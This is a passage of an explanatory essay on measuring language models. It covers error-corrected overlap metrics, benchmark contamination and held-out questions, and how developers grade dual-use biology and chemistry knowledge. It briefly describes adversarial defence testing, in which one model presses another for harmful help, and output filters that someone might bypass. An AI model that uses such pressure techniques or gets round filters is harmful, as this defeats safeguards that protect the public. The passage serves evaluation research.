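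Some reference answers were also wrong. One said that a mother can first feel her baby move at 37 to 41 weeks. Two programs gave the same answer and got a perfect ROUGE-L score. The human graders, who checked answers against source paragraphs, judged only 73.5% of the reference answers correct. When Chaganty and colleagues inspected 30 of the rejected references, they found about 95% were wrong.

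### Why each model needs its own error rates

Estimating one false-pass rate for both models would halve the number of wrong answers that experts need to find. In the keyword example, the pooled rate would be about 0.33, and both models would get a corrected rate of about 52%, eliminating the 14-point difference between them.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse case with real models. A Mistral model judged exam answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology, the difference between the judge's true-pass and false-pass rates was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so its verdicts on Gemma's were almost uninformative. Using shared error rates for both models in biology produced a confident result in the wrong direction.

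The problem is probably at least as serious for overlap metrics, because padding and instructions about length affect their scores so much. Even a new version of the same model may need new error rates.

### How sampling error enters

The correction divides by T − F, which magnifies any error in the numerator, especially when the metric is weak. The estimate of F comes only from wrong answers, which may be scarce. If experts find 20 wrong answers from model B and the metric passes 8 of them, the false-pass rate is 0.40 and the corrected rate is 44%. If the metric happens to pass 10, the corrected rate drops to 29%.

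A corrected rate can even be impossible. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* based one error rate for the film catalogue on only three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

Standard errors show how much this matters. Suppose experts grade a random 200 answers from each model, and the metric has scored so many others that its 60% pass rate is practically exact. The correction's standard error is then approximately:

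√[t² × var(T) + (1 − t)² × var(F)] / (T − F)

Here var(T) and var(F) are the sampling variances of the two estimated rates. The table gives 95% margins of error for this method and two alternatives that use the same number of expert grades.

| Method | Model A (58%) | Model B (44%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correction formula | ± 9.0 points | ± 13.4 points |
| Experts' own pass rate, ignoring the metric | ± 6.8 points | ± 6.9 points |
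| Experts' pass rates among metric passes and fails, combined | ± 5.4 points | ± 6.1 points |

The correction formula does worse than using the expert grades alone, because it uses them only to estimate the metric's error rates and ignores the share of answers the experts marked right. The formula is more useful when the graded sample and the new test have different proportions of right answers, provided that the metric's error rates are the same in both.

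Combining the grades by group avoids this waste. For model A, experts would grade 120 answers that the metric passed and 80 that it failed. If they found that 82.6% of the passes and 21.9% of the fails were right, the overall rate would be 0.6 × 82.6% + 0.4 × 21.9%, or 58.3%. The metric is used only to sort the answers into groups, so its mistakes do not bias the result.

### How little a weak metric saves

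Chaganty and colleagues worked out how much expert time a metric can save when it has a continuous score. Experts grade a random sample, the metric scores everything, and the testers adjust the experts' average:

estimate = experts' average + b × (metric's average on all answers − metric's average on graded answers)

If the graded answers happen to have unusually high metric scores, they are probably better than the rest, so the formula lowers the estimate. The multiplier b depends on how strongly metric scores correlate with expert grades. If they don't correlate, b is 0 and the metric has no effect on the estimate.

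The share of human grading saved is ρ² / (1 + γ), where ρ is the correlation between the metric and the average human judgement, and γ is the noise in individual judgements relative to the real differences between answers. For one of the programs tested, ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.31 with correctness, and γ was 0.95 on that task, so the saving would be 0.096/1.95, or about 5%. Measured savings in the study ranged from 7% to 13%, depending on the task, program and grading instructions.

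Better human grading would have helped more. Chaganty and colleagues estimate that the same metrics would have saved 30% to 41% if the human judgements had contained no noise. With the noise that was present, the formula limits the saving to 1/1.95, or 51%, even for a perfect metric. Clear criteria and trained graders therefore make the metric more useful as well as the grades more reliable.

In 2023, statisticians developed this approach into prediction-powered inference, which gives confidence intervals as well as estimates. A later version, PPI++, tunes the weight given to the automatic scores. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) lists eight papers that apply these ideas to testing AI systems.

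*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) used the method to compare machine-translation systems. In such a comparison, the share of human grading saved is roughly the square of the correlation between two differences: the difference in human ratings of the two systems' outputs and the difference in their metric scores. This correlation is usually lower than the correlation for single outputs. On a Czech–Ukrainian test, it averaged 0.25, compared with 0.43 for single outputs. At a correlation of 0.25, a metric saves about 6% of the human grading.

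BLEU made the comparisons more precise, though much less so than MetricX, which uses a trained model. A metric that tends to rank worse answers higher can also help, because the method gives it a negative weight.

The human grades are essential to the result. When Gao and colleagues relied on the automatic scores alone, the 95% confidence intervals from one language-model judge contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Very small graded samples are also risky. In simulations with 20 graded examples, the usual test found a difference between equal systems up to 12.3% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test, which repeatedly flips the signs of the differences at random, stayed close to 5%.

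### Choosing which answers to grade

Testers can get most of the benefit without fitting a multiplier. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, sorted responses into ten bands by automatic score, sampled the same proportion from each and combined the human averages. In their main experiments, with a quarter of the responses graded by humans, the best possible linear correction reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%. Skipping the bands raised the squared error by 7% to 62% on three collections of human preferences. Ten bands can be too many for a small sample. With 100 grades on one collection that already had four task groups, five bands per group worked better because ten left most bands with only two grades.

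Collecting fewer human grades where the automatic scores suggest little doubt can increase error, and this risk applies to keyword scores too. For one question-answering system, Liu and colleagues tried a rule that cut the number of grades in the highest-scoring band from 25 to 5. The automatic scores in that band were close to 1, but people accepted only 77% of the answers, and the rule raised the squared error by 72%.

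The number of expert grades needed depends on the precision required and the quality of the metric. For a true rate near 50% and a margin of error of 5 points, experts would have to grade about 385 answers without a metric. The table shows how this number falls as the metric improves, assuming that the metric has scored many more answers and that the expert verdicts have no noise.

| Correlation between metric and expert verdict | Answers experts must grade |
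|---|---|
| 0 | 385 |
| 0.31 (ROUGE-L in Chaganty and colleagues' example) | 348 |
| 0.60 (the keyword metric on model A) | 246 |
| 0.90 | 73 |

Two graders per answer would double the work. These samples are also large enough only to estimate an average. If 1% of a model's answers contain a dangerous step, a random sample of 73 has a 48% chance of including none of them, compared with 2% for a sample of 385.

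## What can held-out questions show that a better grader cannot?

Even a perfect grader would pass a correct answer that a student had memorized, as some of Süzen and colleagues' students probably had. To find out whether those students understood prototype programs, the teachers would have had to ask a different question.

Language models pose the same problem on a larger scale because they learn from huge collections of text, which may include the test. Researchers call this contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four models for it by giving them some solved examples and a test question, then letting them keep writing after they had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test with their answers, once copying a typing error from the original. It reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a school science test, and 34.6% of GPQA-Main, a set of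 difficult science questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced none of either.

When the researchers marked every reproduced question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. The lower average may understate ERNIE's ability, because it might have solved some of those questions anyway. The published figures imply that ERNIE correctly answered about 99% of the OpenBookQA questions it had reproduced and about 97% of the others. More careful grading of the same answers can't show whether ERNIE could answer such questions without having seen them or whether the others had leaked too.

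### A road too cold for salt

Suppose a test asks, "What happens to the ice on a road at −3 °C when someone spreads salt on it, and why?" The reference answer is the textbook one, "It melts, because salt lowers the freezing point of water".

This answer leaves out the mechanism's limit. Water molecules pass between ice and the thin film of liquid on its surface. Dissolved salt dilutes the liquid, so fewer molecules return to the ice while others keep melting off it. More salt lowers the freezing point further, but water can dissolve only so much, and even the strongest brine freezes at about −21 °C.

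A second question can use that limit: "The strongest brine freezes at −21 °C. What happens to the ice on a road at −30 °C when someone spreads salt on it, and why?" The question includes the freezing point because someone can understand the mechanism without knowing that number. The reference answer is "It stays frozen, because salt cannot lower the freezing point of water to minus 30 degrees".

One student has memorised the textbook answer and gives it for both questions. Another understands the mechanism and answers the first question with "Salty water stays liquid at that temperature, so the ice turns to brine" and the second with "Even the strongest salt water is solid when it is that cold, so spreading salt does nothing".

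| Question | Student | Perfect grader | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 °C | Memorised the answer | Right | 1.00 |
| −3 °C | Understands the mechanism | Right | 0.10 |
| −30 °C | Memorised the answer | Wrong | 0.58 |
| −30 °C | Understands the mechanism | Right | 0.19 |

The perfect grader can tell the students apart only on the second question. Token F1 scores the student who memorised the answer higher on both questions. Keyword recall also scores that student higher on the second question if the keywords are "salt", "freezing point" and "frozen", giving the memorised answer 0.67 and the correct one 0.33.

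*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly tests whether models can define a concept and then use it. The models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but the paper gives examples in which GPT-4o explained a concept correctly and then failed to use it.

### How an answer can reach a model

Test makers use three main kinds of held-out question:

- **Private questions**, which the test makers have never published.
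- **Post-cut-off questions**, written after the date at which a model's training data ends.
- **Altered questions**, which change a condition in a familiar question so that the memorised answer becomes wrong.

None of these protects against every kind of leak. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts leaks by the remedy each one needs. This table uses the paper's remedies with new examples.

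| What reaches the model | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The question, in any wording | The road-salt question on a revision website | Keep the question private |
| The source behind the question | The textbook chapter that the question came from | Ask questions that combine several sources |
| A later result | The outcome of a de-icing trial that the model is supposed to predict | Ask about matters still unresolved at the cut-off |
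| The general pattern | Hundreds of similar questions about salt and ice | Change the question without changing the skill it tests |
| The answer, during the test | A web page that the model finds with a search tool | Block access and read the logs |

Keeping questions private closes only the first of these routes. Angulo and colleagues also point out that earlier access to material is contamination only when it lets a model reach the score without the ability the test is meant to measure. A cancer registrar tested on the standard codes, for instance, is supposed to have memorised them.

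### Private copies of a public test

The best-known private test of this kind is GSM1k, which Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems like those in GSM8k, a public set of school arithmetic problems, without help from language models. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems. Models that were more likely to generate the text of GSM8k tended to lose more accuracy, which suggests that they had memorised part of it.

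The strongest models of the time did about equally well on both sets. Even the models whose scores fell sharply had learned more than the answers. Phi-2, a small model, lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems. Contamination had inflated its score but explained only part of it.

Public questions don't always inflate scores. *GIM* (2026) compares 47 model configurations on the public and private halves of a test that combines several kinds of reasoning. Ability estimates from the two halves correlated at about 0.97, and no model did noticeably better on the public half.

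Rewording public questions takes less work than writing new ones, but it misses much of the contamination. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) deliberately trained four models on the wording of 100 arithmetic problems. Compared with problems that had not leaked, accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on unseen paraphrases. Comparing the original problems with the paraphrases would therefore show only a 6-point difference. They estimate that this comparison misses 76% of the effect, although the 95% interval runs from 50% to 113%.

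*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorisation as near-exact recall that typically survives only small changes in wording. That definition is too narrow for these results because the paraphrases kept each problem's numbers and answer, so a model could reuse what it had learned even though the wording had changed. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) tested 20 ways of updating a contaminated test. No method resisted contamination significantly better than leaving the test unchanged on every one of the study's five benchmarks.

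### Questions newer than the model

A question written after a model's cut-off can't have been in its training data, even if the question is public. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collects new cases every week from forums where verified physicians give advice. Of the 38 models tested, 32 scored lower on cases from after their cut-off than on the whole collection, but by no more than 4 points. *LiveClin* (2026), another medical test, reports a larger fall for GPT-5, which scored as high as 45.0% on older cases and nearly 10 points lower on newer ones.

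Memorisation could cause such falls, but so could new cases that depend on medical facts the model had no chance to learn. Yan, Ji and colleagues investigated this by giving six models cases from January 2026, first without and then with relevant medical reference material. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | All cases | January 2026 cases | January 2026 cases with reference material |
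|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 39.2% | 36.8% | 37.2% |
| Grok 4.1 | 28.3% | 24.2% | 27.4% |
| GLM-4.5 | 22.5% | 16.2% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.5% | 8.7% | 15.5% |

Qwen3-14B recovered all of its loss, which suggests that it had lacked facts. But the models did not get the same help with the older cases, where their scores might also have risen, so the experiment can't show how much of the fall came from memorisation.

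The absence of a fall in accuracy after a model's training cut-off doesn't rule out contamination either. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn theorems from physics and mathematics papers into 1,643 multi-step reasoning questions. Eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher on questions from papers published after the models' cut-offs. But when three of the models filled in words removed from abstracts in the same collection, they were 0.7 to 2.3 points less accurate on abstracts published after the cut-offs. In a similar test on another set of abstracts, the accuracy of three older models fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points.

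A model may remember a paper's wording from training without this helping it much on questions that require reasoning. Multi-step questions are therefore better for testing understanding, while fill-in-the-blank questions are more sensitive for detecting whether a paper was in the training data.

### Changing a condition

Having memorised a question can make a wrong answer more likely when the question is altered. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with 30 familiar riddles, each changed by a few words to remove the trick. In one of the original riddles, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which is simply three days after he arrived.

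| | Familiar riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine language models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The human results show that the altered riddles were not simply harder. The researchers also asked each model to continue the familiar riddles from their openings. The more closely a model reproduced a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. However, none of the models used extended reasoning, and people expect tricks in riddles in a way that they don't in technical questions.

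The closest technical equivalent is a set of 100 multiple-choice medical questions from *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek et al., 2025). Many of the questions pair a familiar cue with a fact that rules out the usual answer. In one, a patient takes a blood thinner, which often points to bleeding in the brain, but the patient has no brain. The questions required only knowledge that a new medical graduate should have. Five physicians averaged 66%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the study had no unaltered versions of the questions to show how much the unusual facts affected scores.

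In *SciGame* (2026), nine models tried to work out scientific laws from observations. With preset observations, they succeeded in 58.6% of attempts on long-established laws and 21.3% of attempts on recent ones. When the researchers altered the laws, the models did worse on the established group than on the recent one, which suggests that the established laws weren't just easier. Familiarity seems to have helped the models with the true laws and hindered them with the altered ones.

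Recent coding agents also lose accuracy on altered tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compares two agents on 89 programming tasks and on versions of those tasks with changed requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of that fall could be because the altered tasks are harder, and there are no results from human programmers to check this.

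How far scores fall depends on what the test makers change. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, told their writers not to change only the numbers, because models cope well with that. Each altered problem had to require a different method. For example, two cars might drive away from each other instead of towards each other, while the question still asks when they will meet. Models from early 2025 scored 52 points lower on average on the altered problems. Telling the models that the questions were correct as written reduced the fall only to 47 points, so most of it did not come from models correcting an apparent misprint. Changing numbers can lower scores on harder problems, though. *ABench-Physics* (2025) reports that accuracy fell by an average of 22.5% when the constants in physics problems changed.

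Test makers can also remove technical vocabulary from the questions. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes events in worlds with different physical laws, using everyday language and no modern physics terms. A model can't earn marks by repeating terms from the question, and applying the standard laws gives the wrong answer.

### Showing that new questions are equally hard

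A lower score on held-out questions can have two sources:

public score − held-out score = effect of exposure + difference in difficulty

Zhang, Da and colleagues tried to make their new problems about as hard as the old ones by matching the number of steps and the size of the answers. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, other people solved an average of 4.36 new problems and 4.07 old ones. Two models released before GSM8k also did about equally well on both sets. Even with school arithmetic, only 1,205 of the original 2,108 new problems passed the checks, and explanations of specialist mechanisms would be harder to match.

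*Benchmark Inflation* (2024) accepts a new set of questions as equivalent to a public one only if four statistical tests all fail to find a difference. This is a useful minimum, but with few questions the tests could easily miss a real difference. Such differences can be large. Opoku and Banahene cite a case in which rewording alone produced a gap of about 21 points on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, in models that had not seen the questions.

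Opoku and Banahene's solution is to measure how much rewording lowers scores on private questions, which no model can have memorised. If rewording lowers a model's score by 4 points on those questions and 10 points on the public test, about 6 points may come from exposure. The estimate depends on whether rewording would affect both sets equally without exposure, so they report how the result changes if it wouldn't.

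### Secrecy, size and repeated use

Outsiders can't correct a test they can't read. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts examined 98 apparent errors on the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a public benchmark. They attributed 86 to the benchmark, 4 to the grader and only 8 to the model. If the questions had been private, the published scores would not have revealed these faults.

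One of the genuine weaknesses the experts describe resembles the cold-road example. In all four attempts at a problem about an exploding projectile, GPT-5.6-Sol applied a standard centre-of-mass argument without checking that its conditions held. The experts could distinguish this weakness from mistakes in the benchmark only because they could read the questions.

Private tests also tend to be small. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) includes only 16 private tasks based on unpublished laboratory work. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the random error in a score is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions. For a model that gets half its answers right, the 95% margin is about 3 percentage points on 1,000 questions and about 10 on a held-out set of 100.

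Testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers. Zhang, Da and colleagues thought developers were unlikely to train on the questions, but kept some problems unused in case they did. The researchers also promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, or earlier if three open models of different origins reached 95%. Outsiders could inspect the questions once the test was no longer needed.

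A private test can lose its value even if nobody sees the questions. Bean and colleagues warn that developers acting in good faith gradually adopt methods that suit a widely used test. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a model on the same 200 private questions and keeps the one with the highest score. If every version has a true accuracy of 50% and their chance errors are independent, the winner will score about 57% on average.

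Replacing questions limits this. LiveBench, a test built from recent material, replaces about a sixth of its questions each month and all of them in about six months, according to *Position* (2026). But two models tested a year apart then answer different questions, so the test makers have to show again that the old and new questions are equally hard.

### New questions with an old scoring fault

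Held-out questions do not fix the flaws of word-overlap metrics. *LastingBench* (2025) rewrites the passages behind leaked questions so that a memorised answer such as "Dubai" becomes wrong and "Mars" becomes right, then scores responses by exact match and token F1. This works for one-word answers because "Dubai" and "Mars" share no tokens, but it would work badly for explanations. Writers of altered questions try to change as few words as possible, so the old answer and the new reference may share most of their vocabulary, as they did in the example of the road at −30 °C.

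Questions about the future create a similar risk. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) compares models' free-text predictions with the approaches that scientists later published. GPT-OSS scored 4.89 for technical detail but only 2.06 for matching the actual approach. A keyword count could easily reward that detail even when the prediction doesn't match what the scientists did.

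An overlap metric can also exaggerate contamination. Suppose a model answers every question correctly on both a public and a held-out test, but recites the reference answer for half of the public questions. The recited answers have an F1 of 1.0. If its other answers average 0.45, as correct responses did in the general-knowledge study of token recall, the model averages 0.73 on the public test and 0.45 on the held-out one. It appears to know much less about the held-out questions, but the whole difference comes from the recited wording.

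This matters less for short answers. When Zhang, Dev and colleagues scored the older models' filled-in blanks with ROUGE-L, scores fell by 3.9, 5.2 and 5.0 points after the cut-off. With a language-model judge, they fell by 3.8, 5.3 and 3.5 points. Most blanks needed only a word or a short phrase, so a correct answer had little room to differ from the reference.

A calculation shows why test makers need both held-out questions and a better grader. Suppose an answerer who doesn't understand a subject has memorised the answers to 40% of the public questions but only 5% of the held-out ones. The memorised answers always pass, and the answerer's other responses are all wrong. An overlap metric passes 40% of those wrong responses, while a careful grader passes 5%.

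| Scoring | Public questions passed | Held-out questions passed |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap metric | 64% | 43% |
| Careful grader | 43% | 10% |

With only a better grader or only held-out questions, the answerer still passes 43% of the questions. In Kane's terms, a better grader repairs the scoring step, while held-out questions test whether the result generalises to other questions. If they require a new use of the mechanism, they also show whether the result extends beyond the test.

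*LiveMedBench* combines held-out questions with a better grader by grading new cases against criteria written for each one, including penalties for dangerous advice. On 50 cases, these grades correlated at 0.54 with physicians' scores, compared with 0.26 for a language-model judge that gave an overall mark without the criteria.

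## What goes wrong when overlap scores are used to judge dual-use knowledge?

Dual-use knowledge, which includes much of virology and toxicology, has legitimate uses but could also help someone cause serious harm. Before releasing a model, developers test how much of this knowledge it has, then decide whether to restrict its answers. In the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report that accompanies the model, Anthropic asks whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. The company could not say with full confidence, so it applied the safeguards it would need if the answer were yes.

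A count of technical terms is a long way from answering that question. Suppose the worry were that a model might teach beginners to tune pianos. A tester finds that its answers contain most of the listed terms, such as "tuning pin" and "unison". Like the college that tested its refrigeration trainees, the tester has to assume that such answers are right, that the model would do equally well on other questions, and that the answers are enough to do the work, which also takes a trained ear and hand. To conclude that the model would materially help a beginner, the tester needs two further assumptions:

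- The released model would give these answers to a stranger.
- The beginner could not have learned as much from a library book.

Only then does the tester reach Kane's implications step, the decision about what to restrict.

Overlap metrics are unreliable even for judging whether answers are correct. Kaunismaa and colleagues (January 2026) found that keyword grading caught 10.5% of the mistakes planted in chemistry procedures, and that it agreed with experts on 75% of answer pairs, while always choosing the longer answer agreed with them on 72%.

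Mistakes that overlap scores miss are more serious in long procedures. If a model gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole procedure right only about 35% of the time, yet its keyword recall could be close to 1.0. The effect of a wrong step also depends on the reader. Anthropic's testers noticed that people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward.

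### Which mistake costs more

For the college that lets trainees repair refrigerators, a false pass is worse than a false fail, because the college sends out someone who doesn't understand the machine. In a test of dangerous knowledge, a false pass makes a model look more dangerous than it is, but a false fail is usually worse because it makes the model look safer than it is.

Overstating danger still has a downside. In a post about the biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic says that a weaker model answers requests the company considers dual-use, so Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A metric that passes many wrong answers could lead a developer to impose a similar restriction needlessly, although word counts did not cause this one.

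A short calculation shows how unequal costs affect the decision. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous. Restricting it is the better choice if:

p > cost of restricting a harmless model / (cost of restricting a harmless model + cost of releasing a dangerous one)

If releasing a dangerous model is 50 times as bad as restricting a harmless one, the tester should restrict any model whose probability of being dangerous is above 1/51, or about 2%. Suppose the tester initially puts that probability at 10%, and the keyword test wrongly clears 20% of dangerous models and correctly clears 80% of harmless ones. If the test clears the model, the probability falls to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.72), or 2.7%, which is still above the threshold, so the tester should restrict the model.

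False passes can also hide danger when the tester compares two scores. Suppose people answer 20% of questions correctly without a model's help and 50% with it. If a keyword metric passes 85% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, the pass rates are 49% and 62.5%, so a gain of 30 points looks like 13.5 points. The same shrinkage would make it easier for a developer to claim that a new model is no more capable than those already available.

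Averages can mislead too, because someone seeking a dangerous fact needs to get it only once. *Learning What to Forget* (2026), a study of removing knowledge from models, tests each fact that a model should have lost with several rephrasings of the question and keeps the worst result. It takes the average for facts the model should have kept.

### What different questions can support

Many tests of dual-use knowledge avoid free-text answers. The best known is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Nathaniel Li and colleagues published in 2024. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. A program can grade them without comparing wording, but the model only has to recognise the right answer, not write one.

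The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, covers practical problems in laboratory experiments. It is also multiple choice, but it has an expert baseline. BioLP-Bench is open-ended. The model must find a mistake in a laboratory procedure that would make the experiment fail, while ignoring harmless changes, and another model grades its answer.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores on all three for Code World Model (CWM), which writes computer programs, and three other models.

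| | WMDP, biology | VCT, questions without images | BioLP-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 27.3% | 15.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% | 40.7% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% | 25.7% | 12.5% |
| CWM | 78.1% | 23.8% | 17.7% |
| Human experts | – | 22.0% | – |

Lucky guesses explain little of the gap between the first column and the last. WMDP has four choices per question, and correcting for guessing lowers scores only from 78–86% to 71–82%. Which model scores higher also depends on the test. Qwen3-Coder beat CWM by about 5 points on WMDP and lost to it by about 5 on BioLP-Bench, and both differences exceed the margins of error. Since the tests differ in both subject matter and format, the figures can't show how much each contributes to these differences.

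A high WMDP score therefore supports only the claim that the model can recognise facts from these fields, some of which are harmless. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that people read 128 of the computer-security questions and judged that 20 did not test dangerous knowledge, including one about which command compresses files. A low score is more useful, because a model that can't pick out the right answer probably can't produce it unaided.

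The VCT, which tests practical virology problems, supports the stronger claim that Claude Mythos 5.1 has knowledge that textbooks may not supply. The model scored 0.58 on the version with images, compared with an average of 0.221 for expert virologists. The test doesn't show whether a beginner could use that knowledge in a laboratory.

BioLP-Bench comes closest to testing whether a model can tell a fatal mistake from a harmless change, a skill that keyword counts miss. Scoring its answers by overlap would fail to measure that skill. Suppose a bread recipe has a mistaken baking temperature of 20 degrees, and the reference answer is "The oven is too cold". The response "The oven is too cold, the tin is too small and the dough is too wet" has a token recall of 1.0, even though following it would mean changing two things that were fine.

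### Knowledge, refusal and harm in FUSE

Even a perfect knowledge test leaves out whether the released model will share what it knows. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, keep three measurements separate:

- **Knowledge** comes from 3,773 multiple-choice questions in biology and chemistry.
- **Defence** is how well the model holds out when another model presses it for harmful help over five rounds of conversation.
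- **Harm** is how useful its answers to 200 open-ended requests would be to someone with bad intentions, reported alongside the share of requests that produced no usable answer.

Jin and colleagues tested 12 commercial models. These four show why one score can't stand in for the others.

| Model | Chemistry questions right | Defence (0–100) | Requests without a usable answer | Severity of the answers given (0–100) |
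|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.0% | 65.3 | 0% | 69.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.7% | 60.2 | 1.0% | 74.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.2% | 99.6 | 23.0% | 75.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 96.3 | 12.0% | 72.8 |

DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4.5 have about the same level of chemistry knowledge, but their defence scores differ by 39 points. Most of the knowledge questions cover ordinary science, and only 304 concern specific hazards.

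The severity scores are harder to interpret. GPT-3.5-Turbo got fewer than half of the chemistry questions right, yet its answers scored only 3 points below GPT-5.5's. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave up to 25 points each for completeness, practicability, availability of resources and going beyond public information. It gave no separate points for correctness, so a confident wrong answer might score nearly as well as a right one. The severity scores would then have a similar flaw to keyword counts, even though the judge reads whole sentences.

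Three experts scored a sample, and their scores suggest that the judge's were too high. The judge gave 50 open-ended answers an average severity of 60.4, compared with the experts' 42.0, which overstates danger. It gave 50 of the defence conversations an average of 82.5, compared with the experts' 58.7. This understates danger, because a high defence score means a safer model, and this gap was largest for the conversations that the experts considered least safe. Jin and colleagues therefore use the judge to rank models and not to measure absolute risk.

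### How Anthropic grades free text

For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had biology and chemistry specialists work through harmful scenarios with a version of the model that lacked the usual training to refuse, then rate the results. One scale, from 0 to 4, measures uplift, or how much the model adds to what the person could do without it. A 0 means nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search, and a 4 means rare insights that few experts could provide. A second scale, from 0 to 3, measures whether the resulting plan could work.

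The uplift scale measures whether people could have learned as much elsewhere, which comparing an answer with a reference cannot show. The experts also caught mistakes that counting matching words would miss, such as quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more and figures that were guesses.

But there were few experts, and they disagreed. Two of the three chemistry specialists gave the model a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable expert. The third gave it a 0, so the average would be 2, a rating none of them gave.

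Anthropic also ran automated tests on two long virology tasks, where the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 as notable, but exceeding that threshold by 0.01 means little unless testers know how often the grader is wrong, which they could estimate by having experts mark a sample. Small changes in a test can matter as much as grader error. When Anthropic updated the way it ran the VCT, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful.

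Anthropic acknowledges that the grader for a third automated test, which asks for DNA designs, may reject some valid approaches and pass some designs that would not work. The company plans to drop the test because it increasingly doubts that the scores show whether the designs are biologically viable. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, describe a similar shift at SecureBio, which helped create the VCT. They want tests to go beyond "does the model know biology" and measure whether the model expands people's ability to do harm.

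### When silence looks like ignorance

A refusal shares almost no words with the reference answer, so an overlap metric gives it about the same score as an answer from a model that lacks the knowledge. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) tested two small models on WMDP questions with and without the answer choices. The models almost never refused when they could pick a letter, even on questions they usually refused in open form, and they were about as accurate on those questions as on the ones they never refused. Scoring only the open answers would have missed knowledge the models showed when given the choices.

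A missing answer can come from a filter instead of a refusal by the model. In the FUSE tests, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 3.5% of the open-ended requests in words, and another 19.5% came back empty. Jin and colleagues attribute such empty replies to a filter between the model and the user, which a provider could reconfigure or someone might bypass. The model's expected harm score is 58.3 if every empty reply counts as harmless, and 73.0 if we assume it would otherwise have answered those requests as harmfully as the rest.

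A tester may score the wrong model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests in which Anthropic's filters blocked some questions about biology, chemistry and computer security or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. In one program, only a separate log entry recorded the switch. A tester who missed that entry could have taken Opus 4.8's mistakes for Fable 5's.

### Claims that a model has forgotten

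Some researchers try to delete dangerous knowledge from a model instead of training it to withhold that knowledge. This approach, called machine unlearning, alters a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain material. Researchers test it by asking the model about that material and comparing its answers with reference answers. A low score counts as success, so every correct answer that is wrongly marked as a failure makes the method look better.

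TOFU (Maini et al., 2024) is a standard test of unlearning. Researchers train a model on facts about 200 invented authors, then try to remove some of those facts. One of TOFU's measures is ROUGE-L recall, which *Forget What Comes Next* still used in November 2026.

Suppose the question is "What job did the novelist's father have?" and the reference answer is "The novelist's father was a baker", which has four tokens under the SQuAD rules. The last column counts only content words that are not in the question, which leaves "baker".

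| Answer after unlearning | Does it reveal the fact? | Recall | Recall of new content words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The novelist's father was a plumber | No | 0.75 | 0 |
| He baked bread and sold it | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Some say he was a baker, others a tailor | Partly | 0.50 | 1.00 |

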